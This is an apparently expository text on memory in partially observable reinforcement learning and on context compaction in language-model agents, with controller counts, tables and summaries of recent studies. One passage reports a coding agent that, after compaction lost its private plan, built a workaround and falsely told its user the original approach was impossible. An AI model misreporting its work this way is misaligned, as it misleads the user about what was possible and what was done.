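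A *finite-state controller* has a fixed number of memory states. For each combination of memory state and observation, it specifies an action and the next memory state. One bit is enough for the corridor of identical cells. When the bit is 0, the agent goes right and sets it to 1, and when it is 1, the agent goes left and sets it to 0. Starting with the bit at 0, the agent goes right, left, right and gets a return of −3.

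Finding such a controller is difficult. The small maze that Loch and Singh tested has six observations and four actions, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 deterministic memoryless policies. With one bit of memory, there are 12 combinations of bit and observation. For each, the controller chooses one of four actions and one of two values for the bit, so there are 8¹², or about 69 billion, controllers. *Learning Policies with External Memory* treats the bits as part of the environment. The agent sees them as extra observations and changes them with extra actions, so an algorithm for memoryless policies can learn to use them.

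Sinha and Mahajan review a proof that Q-learning over agent states, which are an imperfect memory of the past, still converges under standard conditions, but its final estimates depend on how the agent explored. Two agents with the same kind of memory and unlimited data can therefore learn different policies if they explore differently.

Recurrent networks learn the update rule φ along with the policy. Sinha and Mahajan report that recurrent agents did better in large grid worlds when training also penalised errors in predicting the reward and the next agent state. These errors provide a training signal for storing useful information before the agent has found much reward.

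*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of learned memory. In one task, an agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a key and then a door, and can save time by remembering where they are. The agents trained on runs of 500 steps and then acted for 4,000 steps without further training. Wang and colleagues' own agent keeps a buffer of up to 32 recent steps and a short summary of everything earlier. When the buffer is full, the agent combines its contents with the old summary to write a new one, then clears the buffer. The table gives the number of doors reached per 500 steps.

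| Memory | Size after 4,000 steps | Same room, last 500 steps | Room changes every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| recent steps only | 250 KB | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| recurrent network | 3 KB | 40.6 | 1.6 |
| full history | 24.6 MB | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| recent steps and a rewritten summary | 250 KB | 46.0 | 9.4 |

The agent with the full history had the most information, yet it did worse than both agents with a compressed memory when the room stayed the same. It had never trained on histories that long. A larger Π removes a limit on the best possible policy, but the agent still has to learn a policy that works in the conditions it will face.

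Wang and colleagues checked that the summary guided the agent's behaviour by replacing it with one from a different room. The agent then tended to go first to where the key had been in that other room. The method has limits. After a change of room, the agent recovered in only about a third of cases. The memory needed for training still grows with the length of the task, because each update goes back through every summary.

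### Summaries that language models write for themselves

Agents built on language models face the same problem. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. An agent that writes software may fill the window with files, test results and its own reasoning. It then usually replaces the older text with a summary, a step developers call *compaction*. The summary is an agent state in Sinha and Mahajan's sense, and it can alias histories rather than states. *KVMem* (2026) points out that if two different histories lead to the same summary, the model cannot tell them apart from the summary alone.

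A short record can be enough to solve mathematical problems. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to reason in chunks of about 8,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. At the end of each chunk, the program deletes everything except the question, a short opening passage and the last 4,000 or so tokens. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so the model learns to write down, before each deletion, what it will need afterwards.

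With a total of 24,000 tokens, this model matched or beat one trained with all its reasoning in view. It also kept improving when it could reason for up to 128,000 tokens, while the other model levelled off. The method saves computation because the model never processes a long text at once. For reasoning that averages 96,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 7 months on one H100 processor instead of 27.

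The record can also be too small. Accuracy was lower throughout training when chunks were 2,000 tokens long and half of each chunk carried over. Aghajohari and colleagues also tried crosswords, where a model has to keep track of every word it has filled in. Two larger models with no special training for working in chunks did about as well as usual on 7 × 7 grids but worse on 14 × 14 grids. Training might narrow that difference, but the carried text can still hold only a limited amount of information. Aghajohari and colleagues add that the method could not work for tasks that require finding facts anywhere in a long document.

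*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) proves that the minimum length of a summary equals the *one-way communication complexity* of the task. This is the length of the shortest message that lets someone who has seen only the message answer later questions with a given accuracy. This length depends heavily on which questions might be asked.

One of their examples is an agent that lists the software packages a project uses and must later say whether any of them is on a list of unsafe packages. Suppose the project uses 1,000 packages out of 2⁴⁰ possible names. Writing out the names takes 40,000 bits, and a summary that gives the right answer for every possible package needs at least 30,000, so summarising saves little. A Bloom filter, a compact record that sometimes reports an absent item as present, needs only about 9,600 bits if a 1% error rate is acceptable. But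 if the user asks about 1,000 unsafe packages at once, at least one false alarm is almost certain. Reducing the chance of any false alarm to 1% takes about 24,000 bits.

Actual summaries can be much worse than the theoretical optimum. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a set of 15,000 items and specified that all later questions would be about whether an item was in the set. After compaction, the answers were little better than random guesses, and far less accurate than those from a Bloom filter of the same size. A control experiment showed that the errors came from information lost during compaction. Long lists of arbitrary items are especially hard to summarize in prose. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) also observes that compression discards exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first.

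The theory helps to explain why the mathematical reasoning worked. The question remains in the model's context after every cut, so the model can use it to decide what to write in its notes. A software agent often has to decide what to keep before later steps show what it will need.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a software agent that had found a way to do exactly what its user asked, but whose context filled up before it had built anything. After the context was summarised, the agent built a workaround instead and incorrectly told the user that the original approach was impossible. It had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which the summarising step did not receive.

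Woolford and Suzuki reran the session from just before the compaction. Without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. They also tested three compaction methods, with 35 runs each. Their own method keeps all of the user's messages and the agent's visible prose word for word, shortens the records of the agent's actions, and lets the agent search the full history. With this method, the agent kept to its plan about twice as often as with an ordinary summary or another popular tool. They found the same advantage with a second model, but in the same session, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

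A summary can also improve performance when the model would otherwise run out of space. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) tested compaction on 100 software tasks and found that it raised the success rate in long sessions by 12.3 percentage points. The evidence is moderate (p = 0.043). Compaction helped mainly by giving the model more room to reason at each turn.

Agents can learn what to keep in memory, as the mathematical model did. *MemPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded an agent for writing memories that helped it answer correctly. The agent's accuracy score on long tasks was 26 points out of 100 higher than the untrained model's, and it used about 70% fewer tokens. *MEM1* (2025) trained an agent to merge its memory and reasoning into one running text, and the agent did well on question answering and web navigation. MEM1's training needs tasks whose results a program can check,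 which excludes many open-ended tasks.

Another remedy is to keep the details outside the context. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train software agents to store notes in ordinary files and reread them later. This is a modern form of external memory that uses files instead of bits. The stored text can be far longer than the context window, but the agent must still choose when to look something up and find where it is stored.

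An agent could also wait until it knows each question, then write a fresh summary from its full history before answering. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would take about 26 minutes to write a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history, at a cost of $13 per summary at July 2026 prices.

### Features, larger networks and random actions

Adding a feature can repair either kind of approximation gap, but no combination of existing features can reveal a variable that none of them depends on.

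Adding features gives the agent more to learn, and how much more depends on the policy's formula. If the policy is a table, each additional binary feature doubles the number of inputs for which the agent has to learn an action, so ten features multiply it by 1,024. A linear formula needs only ten more weights, but it can use the features only separately. Adding the product of every pair of features lets it use some combinations, but 100 original features have 4,950 pairs, each needing its own weight. Irrelevant features also give the agent more to learn, as when the taxi agent distinguishes destinations before it has picked up its passenger.

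**Enlarging the network** cannot supply missing information, and it adds many weights. A linear rule with 100 inputs has 101 weights, while a network with one layer of 1,000 hidden units has about 102,000. Worst-case theory suggests that the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. In practice, large networks often need much less, but a more flexible policy can still overfit a small set of recorded episodes. When the good policy is very complicated, letting the agent look ahead with a model, as Dong and colleagues did, may be more efficient.

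**Allowing random actions** requires no new inputs and helps in the corridor of identical cells. It does not help when the agent has only one chance to guess, and it barely helps a linear rule in the four rooms. Sinha and Mahajan also prove that an agent with a clock can do at least as well as any random policy with the same memory by following a fixed schedule of deterministic rules.

Random policies also take longer to evaluate. In the corridor, the best one needs 11.66 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.4. Estimating this average with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 8,800 episodes. One episode is enough to evaluate an agent that always goes right, left, right.

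The table compares the repairs on three of the earlier examples, listing the best return in each case. Every row except the first allows random actions.

| Policy class | Corridor of identical cells | Four rooms, linear rule | Face-down card |
|---|---|---|---|
| deterministic and memoryless | never reaches the goal | 0 | 0.5 |
| random actions | −11.66 | 1/16 | 0.5 |
| larger network, same input | −11.66 | 1 | 0.5 |
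| options for cells that the agent can recognise | −11.66 | 1 | 0.5 |
| one bit of memory | −3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| the right new feature | −3 | 1 | 1 |

It is surprising that one bit of memory repairs the four-room problem, because the agent already sees everything it needs. The rooms come in a fixed order, so the agent can set the bit in the third room, where x₁ − x₂ is 1, and use it in the fourth. The rule "choose action 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2 × bit > ½" is then right in every room, and both this rule and the one that sets the bit are linear. The bit replaces the missing product feature. If each room were drawn at random, a bit set in one room would carry no information about the next, and the repair would fail.
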